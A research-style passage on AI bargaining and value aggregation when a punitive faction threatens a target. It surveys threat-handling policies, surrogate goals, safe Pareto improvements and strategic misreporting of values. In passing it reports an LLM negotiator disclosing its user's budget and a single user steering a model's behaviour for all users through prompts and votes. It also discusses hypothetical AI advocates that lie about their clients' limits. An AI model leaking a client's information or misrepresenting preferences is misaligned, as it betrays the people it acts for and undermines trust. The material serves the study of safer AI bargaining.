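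Anbarci and colleagues left out Nash bargaining because it was hard to analyse, though in simulations it behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky. The later paper *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* includes it and adds the possibility of trade. Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, but when the gains from trade are large, equal sacrifice or an equal split of the gains can support peace without guns. In a punitive negotiation, research into worse punishments would take the place of guns, and an AI that announced its rule in advance would influence how much of that research people did.

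Ray and Vohra (2024) limit what groups can gain from threats by treating the threats as constraints. A deal must give a coalition at least what it could get by leaving, but that amount isn't subtracted from the coalition's payoff the way a disagreement point is. Suppose the hundred punishers have separate seats and could secure 1.05 each without the target's agreement, while the target's fallback is death. Nash bargaining from a fallback of 0 already gives each punisher 1.09, so the threat has no effect as a constraint. If it were part of the disagreement point, it would raise the punishment from 0.89 to almost 1.

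The way an AI calculates threats can also create them. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) studies games with many rounds, where the moves in one round affect the situation in the next. It includes a three-player game in which no smaller group has threat power over the game as a whole, yet a version of CoCo applied round by round still rewards players for being able to steer the game towards good or bad situations. A designer who used such a method would have to check the long-run result as well as each round.

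Another approach is to make threats harmless even though they may still succeed. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives an AI negotiator a second goal, equal in weight to the original. If the target's representative would concede as much to protect a worthless token as to prevent the target's pain, a blackmailer could get the same concession by threatening the token instead. If the talks then failed, only the token would be harmed. The method works only if the blackmailer believes that the representative would respond this way. It can't satisfy a sincere punisher, who wants the target to suffer.

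## Handling threats that the rule does not stop

A bargaining rule determines what the parties get if they accept its result, but a faction can threaten people without accepting anything. It might stay outside the negotiation and announce that it will attack whatever the others agree. It might join the negotiation and then refuse to abide by the result. Or it might bind itself before the talks begin, for instance by building a machine that hurts the target unless someone pays. Even the ROSE value rewards this kind of conditional threat.

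An AI that works out what people would agree to can include a faction that refuses to take part, because it needs only an estimate of what the faction wants. But it can't make the faction accept the result, so the AI and the people it acts for need a policy on threats. Which policy works depends on whether the faction would enjoy carrying out its threat.

### What a few executed threats could cost

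In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill are hopeful about trade between people with different moral views, but they also examine how threats could undo much of its benefit. For example, if one group wants a comfortable, familiar utopia in the Milky Way and another wants to fill the other galaxies with as much happiness as possible, a deal could give both nearly everything they want.

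In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. When two people trade, both can agree that the deal and whatever made their promises binding left the world no worse. If Alice instead threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources, Bob is worse off whether or not he gives in. He would probably prefer that Alice had never existed.

Sincere punishers are hard to classify under this distinction. If they would hurt the target even with no prospect of payment, and they accept land in return for stopping, they are giving up something they want, as people do in a trade. But the target would still be better off if the punishers had never existed.

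Executed threats could outweigh all the good people do, even if they use few resources. Suppose people spend 99% of the world's resources on good things and 1% on carrying out threats. If good and bad count equally, the result is worth 98% of the maximum. If the same resources can do a hundred times as much harm as good, the result is −1% of the maximum, which is worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill give two reasons to expect such an imbalance. Many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones, and some terrible things may take fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for them.

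Some moral views also set an upper limit on how good the future can be, and a small share of resources might be enough to reach it. If such a view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, and doesn't weigh the bad much more heavily, a few executed threats make little difference. If it counts good and bad separately, with a limit on each, then 1% of resources might be enough to reach the lower limit too, and the two would cancel out. Without a lower limit, the future could be far worse than nothing. Views with no upper limit do badly even if they weigh harm no more than good, because their supporters always want more resources and so have less to gain from trade.

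Threats can also cause losses even if no one carries them out. People with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing such threats is worth a lot of effort. Their argument depends on people using a meaningful share of resources to carry out threats, and they don't estimate how likely that is. They say they haven't studied the question closely and that little has been written publicly about it, partly because learning about threats may lead people to make them.

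### Believable threats and worthless promises

Fanatics may make it more likely that threats are carried out. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that people believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises, and that this makes peaceful agreements harder to reach.

The essay's main example is Finland. In 1939 it refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more, and war followed. Two years later, Nazi Germany invaded the Soviet Union despite their non-aggression pact. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, since a small country might distrust any powerful neighbour that asked for territory.

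In the running case, the pattern could arise if the hundred punishers can hurt the target and demand a plot of land worth 0.02 to each of them. The threat is believable because they would enjoy carrying it out. If the target hands over the land, each punisher has 1.02 but could have 1.52 by punishing the target anyway, so the target can't rely on their promise to stop unless somebody can enforce it.

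The opposite is true of people who don't want the target to suffer and would each lose 0.1 by carrying out the threat. The target has reason to doubt their threat, but can expect them to leave the punishment undone after receiving the land. (They may, of course, come back with another demand.)

### Never conceding

A target could adopt a policy of never giving in. If everyone knows about it, people who would lose 0.1 by carrying out a threat have no reason to make one. The policy does not deter the hundred punishers, because a refusal leaves them free to do what they already wanted to do.

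Refusal can still deter people who hate the target if they would lose more by punishing the target than they would gain in enjoyment. If full punishment gives each punisher 0.5 units of enjoyment, but weapons, guards and reprisals reduce their utility by 0.6, they end up 0.1 worse off. If better technology lowers that loss to 0.4, they end up 0.1 better off and refusal no longer deters them, although their hatred has not changed.

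People sometimes carry out threats even when they can only lose by doing so, as some players did in the "nuclear option" experiment by Heinicke and colleagues. They may also punish someone for committing never to concede. Tobias Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Center on Long-Term Risk) that such a commitment makes threateners worse off, which gives them a reason to discourage others from copying it, though he doesn't consider this a decisive objection. The worst case is when both sides have bound themselves, because the punishment then happens even if neither wanted it.

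### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a less rigid policy for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The page *ultimatum game* explains why simpler policies fail. Players who reject every offer below what they consider fair can end up with nothing because they disagree about whether the fair share is $5 or $4.99, while players who accept every offer invite bad ones.

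*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes Yudkowsky's solution, which is to accept unfair offers with a limited probability. Suppose a fair share is 50 out of 100 and the other side demands 60. You accept slightly less than five-sixths of the time, so the other side expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 and gains nothing by being greedy. If the demand was an honest mistake, you will still probably reach a deal.

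This calculation assumes that the other side gets nothing when you refuse. Let F be the fair share, D the demand, and k what a refusal is worth to the other side. If you accept with probability p, the demand doesn't pay as long as

pD + (1 − p)k < F, which gives p < (F − k) / (D − k).

The table applies this to a demand for 60 when 50 is fair.

| What the faction gets if you refuse | Accept less often than |
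|---|---|
| −30 (the threat is costly to carry out) | 8/9 |
| 0 | 5/6 |
| 30 | 2/3 |
| 45 | 1/3 |
| 50 or more | No probability is low enough |

The more the faction enjoys the punishment, the more often the target has to refuse, and every refusal leads to punishment. Above 50, the faction prefers a refusal to a fair deal. The hundred punishers do, since each gets 1.5 from full punishment and only 1 from leaving the target alone.

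The policy can also leave the target much worse off. Suppose giving up some land would lower the target's utility from 1 to 0.4, while refusing would lead to full punishment, at −4. Accepting five-sixths of the time gives the target an average of about −0.33, which is worse than death, while always accepting gives 0.4. Random refusal is a sensible way to haggle over money, but when refusal leads to torture, it makes sense only if the policy almost always prevents the demand from being made.

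### Redirecting threats to something harmless

An AI negotiator can also adopt a surrogate goal, a worthless second goal meant to draw threats away from what matters. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

In Baumann's example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her, so she makes herself care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still give in, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, she survives.

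Alice's new goal should not disrupt her life, and an aversion to platinum spheres of that size won't, because they hardly ever occur. An aversion to all murders would be a bad choice, because Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her. Bob must also find the new threat about as attractive as the old one. If the sphere is too easy to make, Alice invites more extortion, and if it is too hard, Bob goes back to threatening her life. Only the threatener may know how much they would lose by carrying out each threat, for example in reputation, and Baumann (2019) models this difficulty in *Surrogate goals and private information*.

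*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tested whether an AI agent could respond to a threat to burn money as it would to a threat to spend the same money on hurting its client. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios and used them to compare four methods. Simply instructing the model worked much less well than training it on examples. A three-step method did about as well as training and had the fewest side effects. In the three-step method, the model checks for a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. These results are evidence that an agent can behave as intended, at least in constructed scenarios, but they don't show whether a real threatener would choose the harmless threat.

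Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves everyone at least as well off no matter how the conflict would have ended, so the parties don't have to agree on who would have won. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of the game of Chicken.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the agreement |
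|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players agree that if both dare, a lottery will decide whether they crash or both swerve. The other improvements come from an option that gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose it alone, but the two can agree to use it and share the proceeds. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have no reason to change how they play. Both prefer the new game even if each still expects the other to back down.

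Such agreements work when the threatener loses by punishing. If a hundred people would each lose 0.1 by punishing the target, they can instead threaten to destroy something worthless at the same loss to themselves. The target then stays at 1 if the talks fail. The sincere punishers would refuse this substitution because it would lower each of them from 1.5 to 1 or less. Full punishment is on the Pareto frontier, so without side payments, any change that helps the target makes at least one punisher worse off.

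*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies AI agents that can read each other's code and renegotiate when they are heading for a wasteful outcome. The method guarantees each agent at least its worst result on the Pareto frontier, which is −4 for the target in the running example.

Payments make more safe improvements possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if the players can also sell an outsider a contract that pays out according to the result, safe improvements exist in almost every game whose total payoff can vary. If utilities were money, there would be plenty of room for a deal when a lone punisher gained 0.5 and the target lost 5, but none when the punisher gained exactly what the target lost. With a hundred punishers, the total payoff is largest when the punishment happens, so a plan that maximizes the total could at best compensate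 the target.

### Forbidding threats

The parties could instead agree to ban threats and have the AI enforce the ban. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable. Such a contract would make the punishers' otherwise worthless promise reliable, so the target could give in to their demand and be safe. But if the same technology let people bind themselves to threats, it would also make threats that would otherwise be bluffs believable, so the enforcer would have to refuse to uphold such commitments.

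They doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented harmful threats, or that it would last. The running case suggests one reason. Suppose that without a ban the hundred punishers would have a one-in-five chance of imposing full punishment. Each would lose 0.1 on average from the ban, and the target would gain 1. If these were sums of money, the target could easily compensate one punisher for signing, but compensating all hundred would cost 10. Other people could contribute, but they would be paying the punishers for their ability to hurt someone, and the ban was supposed to prevent such payments. People who don't yet know whether they will make or receive threats have more reason to sign, which favours agreeing on a ban early.

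Penalties may not be enough to enforce it. Full punishment is worth 0.5 to each punisher, so a penalty that was certain to follow would have to take more than 0.5 from each of them. If the AI caught only half of them, the penalty would have to take more than 1, which is the whole difference between an unpunished life and death. If it caught fewer than a third, even the death penalty wouldn't deter them. Some fanatics don't fear death. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites interviews with failed suicide bombers, many of whom seem to have believed literally in heaven and hell, and argues that such beliefs make deterrence impossible.

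The AI would therefore have to stop these people from hurting the target, which is much harder if they control their own territory. The fanaticism essay suggests that future weapons or the settlement of space might make even weak groups very hard to conquer. It compares them to North Korea, which has a small economy but can abuse its population partly because attacking it would be so dangerous. Outsiders may also not care enough to intervene, especially if the victims are far away or are digital minds. A ban is more likely to work if it takes effect before any punitive faction has both a powerful AI and territory it can defend.

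### Agreements to refuse at any price

Some philosophers think certain deals are wrong whatever they offer in return. In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, Margalit (2005) calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. The victims usually have no part in making it. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, which wasn't a party to the agreement. Margalit considers that agreement rotten because it was signed with Hitler, who rejected the idea of a shared humanity on which morality depends. In his view, a deal granting the same territorial claim to a respectable German government need not have been rotten.

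By Margalit's definition, a parliament that gave an unrepresented target to the punishers in exchange for their votes would be making a rotten compromise. The Nash settlement of s = 0.89 is a less clear case, because the target has a seat and consents. But the target consents only because everyone would otherwise die, and Margalit holds that the clearest cases of compromise are free of coercion.

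Margalit's one exception is that people should accept a rotten compromise if it prevents much worse cruelty. A faction could exploit this by threatening s = 5 and then offering s = 2 as the merciful alternative, much as Cederborg's heretics accept a lesser hell to avoid a greater one. A designer could limit the exception to cruelty that would happen even if nobody expected a concession. This would stop bluffers from using it, but not sincere punishers. If they could impose s = 5 and no one could stop them, refusing s = 2 would only make the target worse off.

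Margalit also considers how long the cruelty would last. The US Constitution protected the import of slaves for about twenty years, until 1808, and James Madison defended this by pointing out that the previous arrangement had no end date. Margalit objects to sacrificing one generation for the next, and generally rejects compromises that would leave such cruelty in place beyond the horizon of a living generation. An AI might be able to enforce a settlement forever, so if it has to accept some punishment because it can't yet protect the target, the agreement should end as soon as it can protect the target.

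## Getting honest reports of what people value

All the calculations so far have assumed that the AI knows everyone's utilities. The AI has to recognise malice to filter it out, and has to know how much each party wants punishment to apply a bargaining rule. The right to refuse protects the target only if the AI knows what the target would refuse. People who understand how the AI will use this information have a reason to misstate it. Watching people's behaviour instead of asking them doesn't remove the problem, because people who know that the AI is watching can act differently.

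### What a faction gains by lying

The simplest lie is to exaggerate how much one wants punishment compared with staying alive. This changes the Nash solution, although multiplying all of one's utilities by the same number does not. Ten punishers who honestly report a utility of 1 + 0.1s for punishment s get no punishment when a breakdown means death. If they all exaggerate tenfold and report 1 + s, the punishment rises to about 0.82. If only one of them lies, it rises to about 0.37. A hundred punishers gain less when they all tell the same lie, which raises the punishment from 0.89 to 0.98, because honest reports already get them most of what the target will accept.

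A faction can also falsely claim that outcomes it would accept are worse than death. A lone punisher gets nothing by being honest and at most 0.5 by exaggerating. If it instead claims to prefer everyone's death to any punishment below 0.5, the AI looks for a deal between 0.5 and 1, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give 0.75. The target can respond by falsely claiming to prefer death to any punishment above 0.3. No deal satisfies both claims, so the negotiation fails and both die, although both would have preferred any punishment below 1.

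In the third kind of lie, a faction presents a threat as a sincere preference. In the earlier two-party game, where the punishment lowers the target's payoff by 0.6, a faction that gains nothing from punishing gets 0 under the ROSE value. But the AI has to find out what the faction would gain from the punishment.

| Gain the faction claims (the truth is 0) | Payment under CoCo | Payment under ROSE |
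|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | None, and the target suffers | None, and the target suffers |

A faction that convinces the AI it would gain 0.5 from the punishment receives 0.5, more than it would get under CoCo for an honest threat. It has to guess the target's loss, here 0.6, because a higher claim makes the punishment look efficient and earns no money. Since the target's loss limits what the faction can claim, the faction again has a reason to invent worse punishments. If the target would lose 6, the faction can claim a gain of 5.9 and collect 5.9, so lying restores much of what it lost to threat resistance.

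A filter that deletes malicious wishes would remove the incentive for this lie, since people would gain nothing by expressing hatred, whether real or feigned. But it would give people who do hate the target a reason to claim that they only want to be safe.

Punishers can also obtain punishment by lying about how much they value other things. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) describes the familiar bargaining tactic of exaggerating the value of what you give up and playing down the value of what the other side gives up. It shows that this tactic benefits the person using it under an egalitarian rule for dividing goods. The tactic also works against Kosoy's two-stage bargain. Suppose the hundred punishers don't care about a plot of land worth 0.6 to the target. If they report this honestly, the first bargain gives the land to the target, who ends up with 1.6 and no punishment.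 If each claims to value the land at 0.02, they can make the earlier trade of land for punishment, which leaves the target at about 1.

### An advocate for each person

In the same 2021 discussion, Kosoy raised the problem of lying and suggested giving each person an AI lawyer to argue for them in the bargain. People would have no reason to lie to their own lawyer, and skilled negotiators would have no advantage.

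One reply was that each lawyer would have the same reason to lie as its client. A lawyer could rule out some tolerable outcomes by claiming they were worse than death. It would exaggerate until the gain from a slightly bolder lie equalled the expected loss from a slightly higher chance of breakdown, so the chance of breakdown could not be zero. Kosoy agreed that the proposal was not very satisfactory.

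The size of the risk depends on what a breakdown would really mean. Suppose a punisher's lawyer expects a punishment of 0.5 and could get 0.6 by taking a harder line. If a breakdown means death, the harder line is worth an extra risk of up to about 0.9%. If the lawyer knows that a breakdown would really leave the client at 0.95, it is worth up to about 9%. Small risks also add up, and if a thousand lawyers each independently added a 0.1% chance of breakdown, the talks would fail 63% of the time. (Lawyers that could predict one another perfectly might stop just short of that, so the argument assumes some uncertainty between them.)

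Current AI negotiators are less skilful than ideal advocates would be. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, negotiating a rental for a user, disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints. The paper proposes training agents to protect their clients' interests while still exchanging the information a task needs. Such training is sensible for agents that rent flats, but better-trained advocates in a moral parliament might tell the AI less about what their clients would accept. In the bargaining experiments of *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the less informed side benefited from its ignorance, the opposite of what game theory predicts. Today's models are therefore a poor guide to how ideal advocates would behave.

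### Learning values without trusting reports

Kosoy also suggested several other possibilities. A less powerful AI could help upload people's minds so that the bargaining AI could read their values directly. Perfect lie detectors could enforce honesty, although Kosoy wondered whether they would catch self-deception. A fanatic who has talked himself into an exaggerated hatred would pass a lie detector test.

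The AI could instead learn from what people did before they had any reason to impress it. This seems to be the most useful suggestion against punitive factions, because it would expose both hatred that people later adopted for gain and hatred they only pretended to feel. Kosoy doubted that past behavior contains enough information. Few people have had to choose between something they value and a stranger's lasting pain, so the AI would have to guess how they would make that trade-off from much smaller acts.

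Finally, the designer could rule out the most blatant lies by limiting in advance the values the AI accepts. If the AI capped everyone's gain at 0.2 per unit of punishment, ten exaggerating punishers would get about 0.45 instead of 0.82. But they would all claim the maximum, and a similar cap on fear of pain would discount a torture survivor's real fear.

### What theory allows

Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if at least three outcomes can win, people may rank them in any order, and the voting rule uses no chance, then the rule is strategyproof only if one fixed voter always gets their way.

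Dishonest voting can protect the target of a punitive faction. In a parliament with 37 punishers, 34 farmers and 29 builders, where the largest bloc wins, honest voting leads to full punishment. The builders can prevent this by voting for the farmers' plan, even though they prefer their own.

In some narrower problems, people can't gain by misreporting what they want. If the only question is the level of punishment, and everyone likes a level less the further it is from their favourite, choosing the median favourite is strategyproof. With a hundred punishers and one target, however, the median is 5.

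Choosing a dictator by lot also rewards honesty, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and the person who cast it then gets exactly what they put on it. But the lottery leaves the target at −3.95 on average. Nash bargaining with death as the fallback is far better for the target even though people can manipulate it, because it keeps the target above 0 however much the punishers exaggerate their wish to punish.

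*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss in total welfare from such a lottery has no upper limit. The loss is greatest when a small group cares intensely about something and an overwhelming majority weakly prefers the opposite. A target facing many mildly vindictive people is in that position.

*Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that Nash bargaining is not strategyproof, even when people either want an item or don't. But the gains from lying may be small. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) study voters who divide a budget among projects that each voter either likes or dislikes. Earlier work showed that no strategyproof rule can be efficient and also guarantee every voter something. Aziz and colleagues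 show that a voter can at most double their utility by lying under the Nash product, while under a rule that favours the worst-off, the possible gain grows with the number of projects. In their simulations, at least one voter could gain by lying under the Nash product in almost every case, but never by much.

This result limits how much the liar gains, but the target can lose far more. When one of the ten punishers lied, the liar's utility rose by less than 4%, while the target's fell by 37%.

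### Being paid to give up bad values

People who expect payment for giving up a bad value have a reason to acquire it. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) discusses deals between people with different moral views. In one example, Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Ord notes that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop.

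Such deals also need what Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul would otherwise have gone on eating meat, which even Paul may not know. Contracts can't settle this question, and it gets harder to answer the longer a deal lasts. A target who pays a faction not to hurt them faces the same problem, because the payment is wasted if the faction would never have acted. Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest in short agreements between friends or people of known good character, which are very different from a permanent settlement with people who say they hate you.

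Ord doubts that bad incentives would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good. This is less reassuring when an AI applies a bargaining rule such as ROSE, because the AI calculates the target's concession and the target can't withdraw it. Even if concessions were voluntary, each target might reasonably make one for their own safety, although together the concessions would encourage more people to become hateful.

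A faction can also gain by changing other people's values. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) classifies ways to manipulate an AI that follows society's combined values. Besides misreporting their values, people could kill those who disagree, force them to assimilate, or create many artificial minds that share their own views. If propaganda made half of the target's 900 mildly sympathetic bystanders indifferent, the punishment would rise from zero to about 0.79, and a lie detector would not help because the bystanders would be reporting honestly. Baum notes that few AI systems of this kind exist, mainly for research, so the evidence comes from human politics.

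### Strategic feedback in training

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who rate language models' answers for training become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that even one ordinary user can have a lasting effect on a model's behaviour for all users, using only prompts and votes on its answers.

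Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which a rater gains by feigning hostility to what another rater wants. Each of the two raters cares about a different feature of the model's behaviour. Option A is worth 1/2 to each rater, while option B is worth 3/4 to the first and nothing to the second. A method that maximises the total chooses A if both report honestly. If the first rater pretends to dislike the feature the second wants, the method chooses B, so the first gains 1/4 and the second loses 1/2.

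Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the result of such a method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. They also show that with k raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater gains by lying, can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare. Their partial solution estimates each rater's values, takes the median on each feature and allows for errors in the estimates. The gain from lying shrinks as each rater supplies more data, provided that the model can adjust each feature independently. But if one of the features were the target's suffering, the hundred punishers would determine its median.

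Simpler training methods give raters less to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if raters answer consistently and the developer pools their answers anonymously, training in effect counts votes on each question. Under their assumptions, raters gain nothing by lying, but they also have no way to show that they care more than others. The researchers also tested several methods on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. Pooled training, a dictator lottery and maximising total welfare all left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Setting a minimum welfare for everyone prevented this, but average welfare fell further as the minimum rose. A minimum could also protect a target, but punishers could then claim that they fall below it whenever the target goes unpunished.

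Averaging also lets a large group gain by exaggerating its preferences. Feffer (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, summarises a study of a system that averages people's moral preferences. A minority of 30% gets its way in fewer than 30% of decisions when everyone reports honestly. If people report strategically, the majority can exaggerate just enough to cancel out the minority's influence and win every decision. This outcome is stable only if the majority is large enough and the two groups' real preferences are fairly close, so it fits a mild disagreement better than a conflict between punishers and their target.

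Checking reports against facts works better when there are facts to check. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, design a system that gives more weight to people whose past reports were accurate. They prove that honest reporting is the best strategy under this system for questions such as whether a road is congested, which sensors can answer later. The system could not check reports of how much a punisher wants someone to suffer, because no sensor can measure that.

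### Letting one group overstate its wishes

A designer can test for this weakness by giving an invented faction true utilities, letting it report false ones, and measuring the results by the true ones. In the table, five punishers with utility 1 + 0.1s report 1 + s, while the target reports honestly. The first three rules assume that everyone dies without a deal.

| Rule | Punishment if honest | Punishment after the lie | Each punisher's real gain | Target's loss from the lie |
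|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Nash | 0 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Dictator by lot | 4.17 | 4.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash, starting from respected rights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery passes the test only because the target fares terribly under it from the start, so the designer has to look at the level of punishment as well as the change. Respected rights do well on both measures, because the target can refuse any punishment, however much the others claim to want it. This protection depends on the AI knowing that the target would refuse, but the target has no reason to hide that.

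The designer should also test what happens when the faction lies about matters other than punishment, because a test limited to exaggerated hatred would miss the hundred punishers who pretended to want the land.
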